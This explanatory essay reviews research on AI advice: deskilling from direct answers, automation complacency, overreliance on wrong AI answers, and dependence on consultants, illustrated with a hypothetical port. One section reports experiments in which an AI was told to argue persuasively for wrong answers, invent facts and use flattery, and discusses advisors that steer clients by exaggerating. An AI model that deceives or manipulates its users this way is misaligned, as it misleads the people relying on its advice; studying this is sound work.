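All of these models are now out of date. The Kenyan mentor ran on GPT-4, the two experiments with assisted managers used GPT-4o, and the best forecasters in the tournament were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The leading companies have since released much stronger models, which probably forecast better too. In the tournament, models that scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, tended to forecast better, but the link was weak. Claude models ranked near the bottom among the AI models despite good scores on most general tests, so companies should test a new model on the kinds of forecasts they need before relying on it.

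The client's judgment is most likely to do harm when the AI has the better record, both have the same information, and the options have already been identified. A port that screens 200 small investment proposals a year is in roughly this position. If its managers reorder the AI's list because of a general feeling about the proposals, they will probably make it worse. They should change it only for a fact that the AI didn't have, as with Meehl's broken leg, and track how often such changes turn out well.

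Newer models strengthen the case for deferring to the AI on such lists, but private information is still needed. The port's managers may know that a proposal's sponsor is about to resign, or that the town would fight a new access road. They need judgment to notice that such facts matter. They can then tell the AI some of them, which is often better than adjusting its answer by hand, because the AI can weigh the new facts against everything else.

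For the second terminal, the board's judgment has more to add. Nobody has given the directors a list of options, the AI has no record on decisions of this kind, and the port will bear the consequences of their choice. They have to decide what the port is for, which suggestions it can carry out, and whether a popular strategy suits this coast. There is less evidence that people do these things well than that they rank options badly. The evidence that they do them well comes mainly from the Kenyan owners, and the same freedom to choose left the weaker half of those owners worse off. So a board should not assume that its judgment adds value just because the decision is important. If it records its own view before seeing the AI's advice, it can later check which was right when they disagreed.

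## Do direct answers weaken people's skills?

If decisions like the second terminal still need the board's judgment, it matters whether years of taking AI advice would weaken that judgment. Nobody has tested this on boards. Researchers have given people an AI to help with fractions, reading, programming or puzzles, then taken it away and measured how well they did without it. Others have studied doctors and pilots who learned a skill before a machine began to help them with it.

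### When the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some of them had access to GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these, while a control group that had worked alone throughout solved 74%.

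Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded people. They wanted to remove those who couldn't do fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost its weakest members while the AI group kept most of them.

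The second experiment fixed this. Everyone began with three easy problems and no help, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. Each group then lost about 12% or 13% of its members. The control group also got a sidebar of solutions its members had already seen. The sidebar disappeared at the same point as the AI, so a sudden change of screen could no longer explain a drop. The third experiment repeated the design with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

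| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better controlled | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

With the fix, the gap in fractions shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is still unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.019). The difference in skipped problems in that experiment could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it makes them do worse.

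It is less clear that anyone lost a skill. People in the reading experiment had the AI for only five questions, and answering five questions without it wouldn't make anyone a much better reader. The AI group may instead have tried less hard once the help was gone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty. A planner whose job depends on a forecast has more reason to try hard.

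### Answers and hints

At the end of the better-controlled fractions experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that answers do the damage and hints are harmless. Those who wanted answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but a test that short can miss real differences. The best reason for caution is the remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI at all. They had practiced much as the control group had, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. The AI is unlikely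 to have caused that difference. People who ignore an AI that offers answers are probably more motivated or better at fractions than most.

Still, people were randomly assigned to the AI group or the control group, and the AI group did 6 points worse on average. If those who asked for hints or ignored the AI lost nothing, the answer-seekers lost about 10 points on average (6 divided by 0.61, their share of the group), close to the 12 points by which they trailed the control group. This estimate depends on an assumption nobody has checked, but it suggests that self-selection doesn't explain the whole 12-point gap.

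A school experiment comes closer to a fair test because the researchers decided which kind of help each student got. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which took place at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practiced with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some with neither.

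KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test taken without the chatbot. Students with a tutor version of the chatbot solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as those who had practiced without AI.

The tutor version prevented the loss but produced no gain, even though the students had solved more than twice as many problems with it. The two chatbots also differed in accuracy, not just in whether they gave hints or answers. The researchers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot, an early GPT-4, often got the problems wrong. Some students may have learned less because they picked up its mistakes, which a current model would rarely make in high school math.

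### Programmers learning on the job

Students and online volunteers differ from the staff of a planning department. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people who already programmed regularly, most of them for a living. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a little-known software library for running several jobs at once. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

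According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had more practice at a skill people need to check an AI's work.

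Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
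| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and again people chose their own way of working. Still, the two people in the last row got finished answers, as the people in the first row did, and then questioned them. If larger studies found the same result, an advisor could give its recommendation first without harming the client's skill, provided the client then made an effort to understand it.

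An older experiment found no harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learned to program with or without an AI that wrote code for them. Those with the AI did better during training and just as well once it was gone. A week later they did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. However, the training also had them modify code by hand without the AI, so they could not hand over all of the work.

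These studies are hard to run because people use AI even when researchers ask them not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stronger warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, but any cheating on the final problems could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it was.

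### Time spent thinking alone

If people can use AI and still learn, something other than the amount of use must determine whether they learn. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) looked for that factor in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a study in which 124 American graduates worked on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues to the order of six objects. Participants solved some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then solved more alone. Each request for help revealed where one object belonged, and the researchers deducted a fraction of a point for it. The penalty was smaller for some people than for others.

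People with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as people with expensive help. In the final round, they were as accurate as people who had never had access to help, but took about 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. All groups improved with practice, and those with cheap help improved least. However, the differences in help requests and overall improvement were not statistically significant.

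The more useful finding is that people improved more when they spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before first asking for help, even after allowing for their ability at the start. The researchers estimate that one extra minute of independent work out of the 20 minutes was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The number of times people asked for help made no difference to how much they improved.

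At the port, one planner might work on a traffic forecast all morning before asking the AI, while another asks right away. Both have made one request, so a company that tracks how often staff use AI would see no difference between them. These results suggest that the first planner would learn more. But the puzzle solvers chose when to ask, and those who waited longer may have been more determined people who would have improved faster anyway.

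### Not noticing the difference

A manager who doesn't know that a skill is slipping has no reason to do anything about it, and the Turkish students mostly didn't know. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. KQED reports that those who had learned less with the ordinary chatbot didn't think it had held them back.

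Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have judged their own learning more accurately. Those who had used AI reported learning less than the others did, and they had learned less. Adults who program for a living may have a clearer idea of what it means to know a tool. At least some people who rely on AI, then, seem to notice that they are learning less.

Other people can misjudge it too. When Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle round to predict performance in the final one, they overestimated the people who had used AI and underestimated those who hadn't. A chief executive who judges the planning team by the reports it writes with AI would make the same mistake, because the reports might improve every year while the planners became worse at writing them without AI.

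### Doctors who already had the skill

Experiments with learners can show that people fail to acquire a skill, but not that experts lose one. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI on some days, but not others, to mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations in the three months before the AI arrived with those on days without it in the three months after.

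The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The decline remained when the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex.

In a before-and-after study, anything else that changed over the same period could explain the result, and a lot changed here. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, which raised the number of colonoscopies from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors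 might have found fewer growths simply because they were busier and more tired. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, which can happen when an unusually good spell ends.

The study's lesser-known results from days when the AI was on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. If the AI helps, as randomized trials had found, the rate should have risen. Doctors who rely on an AI may look less carefully even when it is running. Or the patients who came in early 2022 may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain part of the apparent deskilling. The drop on AI days is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't settle the question.

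Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called this "skill reallocation". A doctor with a reliable AI may give less attention to spotting growths and more to examining every fold of the bowel. They considered this harmless unless the hospital lets the old skill lapse and then needs it. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions.

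A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis differently. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
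|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor might relax on an occasional day without AI, then recover after a few weeks of having to look carefully.

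The Norwegian result also has limitations. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The group also gained well over a year of experience during the trial, and ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

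Together, the colonoscopy studies give reason to watch for deskilling in experts but don't establish it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A small study points the other way for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the later work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI.

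### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off more and more of the equipment, in steps described by Inside Science. Without the autopilot, pilots had to steer by the computer's instructions. Without those instructions, they had to work out from their instruments where to steer. With everything off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

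Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots could still control the aircraft and scan their instruments well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had much more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner called these tasks "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots who let their minds wander more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at them.

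The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't show how good the pilots had been before years of automation. But the pattern is more relevant to strategy than the fractions. A planner whose AI watches the shipping market may remember how to build a spreadsheet but could lose track of which customers are restless and what the rival port is doing, because nobody has to keep it in their head anymore.

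### Players who got better

Chess and Go programs have outplayed people for years, and human players have improved. In *Training with AI* (2023), Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied early chess computers sold for home use. Good human opponents were scarce in many places, but a computer was always available. The computers reached players at different times, so the researchers could compare players who had access with those who didn't, and they found that access made players better. The computers didn't fully replace human opponents, because they didn't make typically human mistakes and players who trained on them didn't learn to exploit such mistakes.

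*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions became clearly better after programs overtook the best humans in the 2010s. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier new moves. Some of the gain may have come from memorizing openings the programs often played, but the players still had to remember them in games where they couldn't consult a program.

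This is strong evidence that a superior machine doesn't have to make people worse, but the conditions were unusually good. A Go program can grade a move in seconds, so a player who disagrees with it can try the alternative and see what happens. The game ends the same day with a winner. And because competitive players must play without help, they can benefit from a program only by learning from it. Even in chess, the effects depend on the type of help. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Stefanos Poulidis and others, which found that an AI that tells players what to do has different effects from one that only tells them where to pay attention.

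The port's managers have none of these advantages, because feedback on a terminal is slow and nobody makes them decide without the AI. A simulator of the kind de Geus wanted would partly make up for the slow feedback.

### From minutes of fractions to years of strategy

Liu and colleagues gave people an AI for ten or fifteen minutes and tested them right afterward. They say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows or fades with daily use. The effect could compound over years, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation and fading skill. It could also wear off when people have to work alone again, as the Norwegian results suggest. So we can infer almost nothing from the 6-point gap about the size of any effect on a planning department.

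The closest thing to long-run evidence comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 for signs of AI use. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. Newcomers who reached one of those competitions tended to do better in contests that ban AI if they had moved further toward AI-style practice.

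The researchers think such contests select for people who use AI to practice more rather than less. The contest might also give people a reason to use AI that way, as the rules of chess do. Both explanations fit the data, as does the possibility that elite programmers are simply different. But the study suggests that the difference between learning with AI and relying on it can last for years.

For most jobs, nobody has records like these. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and that AI companies can see how huge numbers of people use their products but not what they learn. Impressions from inside companies are a poor substitute. Half of the 70 senior executives in a 2026 BCG survey said they already saw deskilling in their organizations, but the sample is small and BCG sells advice on adopting AI.

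Strategy also differs from fractions in how quickly people learn from their mistakes. In Liu's experiments, anyone who got a problem wrong immediately saw the correct solution, so they learned from practice. Managers learn much more slowly from practicing strategy, so they may lose less skill by handing that practice to an AI than the experiments suggest. But slow feedback also means that a manager who is getting worse will find out much later than a student who fails a test.

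The port's directors won't lose much skill at approving terminals either, because they do it too rarely to be in practice. The skills at risk are the ones staff use every week, such as forecasting traffic, reading the shipping press and arguing about what a customer's silence means. The studies of beginners are most relevant to these skills, because people learn them by doing the work and an AI can now do much of it. Shen and Tamkin's participants had to work out what to ask the AI, which took some of them several minutes and probably taught them something. The researchers expect a larger loss from newer AI agents that don't need such questions.

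Relying on the AI's forecasts is therefore riskier for the port's new recruits than for its veterans. A veteran who has built forecasts by hand for fifteen years may get rusty but, on the Norwegian evidence, might recover fairly quickly. A recruit who has only ever approved the AI's forecasts would still have to learn how to make one. A rule that planners forecast before they see the AI's estimate would matter most for recruits.

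## Do clients notice when the advice is wrong?

An experienced planner whose skills are intact can still miss a bad forecast by not looking at it closely. Engineers relied on people to check machines in factories and cockpits long before chatbots existed, and psychologists have studied for decades how well people do it.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described factory operators who have to monitor the computer that took over their work and step in if it makes a mistake. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operators do, yet expects them to judge whether it is doing the job well. To do that, they need to know what correct behavior looks like. The computer also weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, so the operators can only decide whether its results seem acceptable.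 Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. A well-written board paper can similarly hide a weak assumption, because the paragraph containing it reads as smoothly as the others.

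Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people notice an automatic system's mistakes. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while the system looked for malfunctions and missed some of them. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it alternated every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were much worse than those in the alternating group at spotting the malfunctions the system missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people spotted malfunctions very well, however reliable the system was.

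The port's chief executive, who might read an AI forecast between a labor dispute and a call from the big shipping line, is more like the people who were also steering and managing fuel. Experience may not help much. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in both experts and novices when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. A board therefore shouldn't assume that ten experienced directors will catch what one would miss. In a later article, also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch considers the problems Bainbridge described still unresolved.

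### Following a confident wrong answer

A chatbot gives reasons, which ought to make its mistakes easier to catch than those of a control system that gives none. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

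Participants with access to AI could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles, while people with AI solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more of its wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

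Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure probably overstates it, because the AI's wrong answers were ones that already tempt people, and some participants may have made the mistake themselves before finding that the AI agreed. The drop in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm, and it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

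In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether people would check the AI's answers more carefully if they had a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants who had neither the money nor the feedback, but they still followed more than half. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, because the same people got both.

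The participants were volunteers solving short puzzles, and no colleague would question their answers. Wharton Executive Education (2026) nonetheless presents these findings as significant for anyone who manages people.

A client can also protect itself by admitting that it doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong and let participants decline to answer any of them. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI more than doubled people's confidence while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

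This changed only a little when people gained or lost 10 cents per answer and the researchers reminded them of it before every question. Those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, while people without AI declined 41% of the time with the same stakes. Few people care much about 10 cents or a film costume, and newer models got most of these questions right. But "we don't know yet" can be a valuable conclusion for a board, because it may lead the port to wait or to build in phases. A board can more easily overlook that conclusion when its advisor always has a recommendation ready.

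### Recruiters and consultants

Two older studies tested professionals. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School asked 181 recruiters to judge applicants' math ability from 44 résumés. The recruiters got advice from algorithms that predate ChatGPT, and some had a better algorithm than others. Those with the better algorithm spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the advice more readily, and were less accurate than those with the worse algorithm, who had stayed alert.

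*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 BCG consultants, some of whom were given GPT-4. It helped with many tasks, such as developing ideas for a new product, but the researchers had designed one task to mislead it. Consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and details in the notes changed what the figures seemed to show. About 84% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it.

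GPT-4 is now far out of date, and current models would probably read the notes correctly. The finding about the consultants may stay relevant for longer. They had the evidence and were good enough at the task to solve it alone, but many still submitted a wrong answer. The researchers picked a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the study can't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work.

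### When a better advisor leaves the client no safer

If better advice makes people check less, an improved AI may not reduce the number of mistakes that a client acts on. Let *e* be the share of the advisor's recommendations that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that the client catches. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and still get past the client is

*e*(1 − *c*).

The figures in this table are invented.

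| Advisor is wrong | Client catches | Bad advice that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 60% of errors | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 4% | None | 4% |
| 1% | None | 1% |

Suppose the port starts in the first row and then buys an advisor that makes half as many errors. If its planners keep checking as before, the share of bad advice that gets through falls from 4% to 2%. If they relax and catch only 10% of errors, it rises from 4% to 4.5%. If they stop checking altogether, the port is better off than at the start only if the advisor is wrong less than 4% of the time.

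By the same break-even rule as for building judgment, checking can still be worthwhile when the advisor's error rate is well below 4%. If checking a recommendation costs $20,000 of the planners' time and an error could lose $10 million, planners who catch only 10% of errors can stop checking once the error rate falls below 2%. If they catch 60%, checking is worthwhile until the rate falls below about 0.3%.

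Even if the port knew its advisor's average error rate, the average could mislead it. An advisor could be wrong 1% of the time overall but 20% of the time when trade routes are shifting, which is when the port is most likely to ask whether to build.

### No answer key

The port can't check advice about a terminal within minutes, as a pilot can check the autopilot against another instrument. Even if it somehow learned whether ten major recommendations were right, a perfect record would be weak evidence about whether its advisor is wrong 5% or 10% of the time. An advisor that is wrong 5% of the time has a 60% chance of getting all ten right, and one that is wrong 10% of the time still has a 35% chance.

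Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, showed how much people depend on finding out the right answer to notice that advice is wrong. In one of their experiments, students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to invent facts. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the last conversation, it argued for the wrong answer with every student, on the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

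| Students persuaded of the last wrong answer | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad advisor. Among students who did not see them, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the AI that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, but they followed both equally often.

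Feedback also had a drawback. After students had seen the AI be right four times, two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been sure of when it advised otherwise. Likewise, a good record on the port's quarterly forecasts could lead a client to trust an advisor more than it should about the terminal.

Clients who don't know the right answer can still look at the evidence behind the advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people recruited online review an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away. Whether the AI was right or wrong, participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information. In earlier research, people opened links to outside websites only 22–28% of the time. People seem willing to check when checking is easy and judging the AI is their whole task, as it was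 in this study. The port's advisor can attach shipping data to its forecast, but no document can show what traffic will be in eight years.

Strategy has one advantage over flying, which is that a board can take weeks over a recommendation and assign one person solely to look for faults in it. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study were good at catching malfunctions when that was their only task.

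### Can an advisor steer its client?

An advisor might also push a client toward a conclusion on purpose, for instance because its vendor would profit. Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 studies led by Kobi Hackenburg, which found AI at least as good at changing political opinions as expert consultants and debaters. In Jones and colleagues' own work, a conversation with the AI persuaded 42% of students to accept a wrong answer, while a one-line message stating the same answer persuaded 17%. In a separate experiment, participants accepted the AI's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

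The students also had trouble telling why an advisor was wrong. Those who discovered that it kept giving wrong answers thought honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. A board that catches its advisor in a mistake may have the same difficulty, and so may not know whether to check the advisor's figures for errors or stop using it because it is deceptive.

These experiments involved students and an AI instructed to persuade them. Studies of political and social opinions usually find shifts of around 10 percentage points, much smaller than some of the shifts in these experiments. Directors can also ask colleagues who haven't spoken to the AI. The results show that an AI can talk people into false conclusions, but not how easily one could steer a board over several years.

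### Clients who ignore good advice

Supporters of giving answers can reply that clients also reject advice they should take. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reviews a long line of research on "egocentric discounting", the tendency to favor one's own opinion over an advisor's. Some people also stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms them. Researchers have found that staff in warehouses, fashion shops and radiology departments follow a system's recommendations only part of the time.

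These findings are compatible with the experiments on overreliance. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their own answers. A board might therefore accept a bad forecast about a market it doesn't know but dismiss a good warning about a customer it has dealt with for twenty years.

Discounting the advice doesn't protect a client from steering either, because an advisor that expects the discount can exaggerate. Suppose the board expects traffic of 1 million containers and always settles halfway between its own figure and the advisor's. An advisor that wants the board to plan for 1.6 million can say 2.2 million. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, advisors do this whenever they know how much weight the client gives them. If they expect the client to consult a chatbot too, they shift their advice to offset the chatbot's.

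Rejecting good advice also changes the value of checking. Let *f* be the share of good recommendations that the client rejects. If rejecting good advice costs as much as following bad advice, a client that checks does better than one that accepts everything only when

*e* > *f*/(*c* + *f*).

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. At those rates, checking helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so checking helped. People given financial incentives and feedback rejected 42% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones, which lowers the threshold to about 16%. Both thresholds are slightly too low, because some people rejected a wrong answer and then gave another wrong one.

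A strategic advisor built on a current model may well be wrong less often than either threshold, at least on questions with clear answers. If it is wrong 5% of the time and the port's planners catch 60% of its errors, their checking does more harm than good once they reject more than about 3% of its good advice. Telling planners to be more skeptical could easily push them past that limit, unless they also get better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

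## Do organizations become dependent on outside advisors?

The port's planners can learn to tell good advice from bad only if the port keeps employing planners and giving them difficult work. AI advisors are too new for us to know whether their clients will do this. But companies and governments have bought strategic judgment from management consultants for decades, and researchers have followed some of those clients for years.

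### The charge against consultants

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington of University College London made the best-known case against the consulting industry in *The Big Con* (2023). According to Radanović's *Book review* (2024), they ask what happens to an organization's "brain" when someone else does the work the organization would have learned from.

In an interview with Green for The New Republic, *How Consultants Mangle Government*, Mazzucato explained how governments come to depend on consultants. A government comes to believe that it is bad at running things, so it stops investing in its own abilities and hires consultants. Its officials no longer learn by doing the work, so they become less capable, and the government needs consultants even more. Huang and Vishnoi model much the same loop for one person and an AI.

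She doesn't think every contract has this effect. A government loses something important when it hands over a core function, but not when it takes advice on its catering. Her example of handing over a core function is the American health insurance website that more than 55 contractors and consultancies built, and that crashed when it launched in 2013.

Consultancies can also create demand for themselves. When Mazzucato advised Italy on its recovery from Covid-19, she found 13 people from McKinsey in the room. The head of the commission told her not to worry, because they were working for free. She calls this "lowballing", since a firm that has heard all the planning is well placed to win the paid work that follows. Denmark's government, elected in 2019, decided to halve its spending on consultants. Collington says it set up its own consultancy so that ministries would not suddenly lack people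 who could do the work.

Mazzucato and Collington chose these cases to illustrate their argument. The cases make the mechanism plausible, but they can't show how common it is among the many clients who never make the news.

### Hospitals that kept buying

The most systematic evidence that organizations become dependent on outside advisors comes from England's hospital trusts, the public bodies that run its hospitals. Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *The management consultancy effect*, analyzed four years of data on 120 trusts. Trusts that had spent heavily on consultants tended to keep doing so, even though they had not become more efficient. PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, the researchers' own summary, adds that outsourcing and privately financed building projects had worse effects on efficiency when trusts used consultants to carry them out.

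The researchers call this "demand inflation". Past spending would also predict future spending if some trusts had a lasting need, such as a ten-year building program. However, the heaviest users were not the worst performers, and they had relatively more managers, so they don't seem to have been making up for poor performance or a shortage of managers. A trust might still keep hiring consultants for reasons that don't show up in efficiency figures, such as needing a report to help it win an argument with the government.

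An earlier study by the same group found that consultants made trusts less efficient. Sturdy and Kirkpatrick put the loss at 3.5% to 8%, depending on the measure, but Warwick Business School describes it as "quite small", at £10,600 per trust per year before fees. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a trust with thousands of staff spends hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and 3.5% of that would be millions. If the £10,600 figure is right, the consultants did little harm, and the main cost to an average trust was the £1.2 million it paid them each year.

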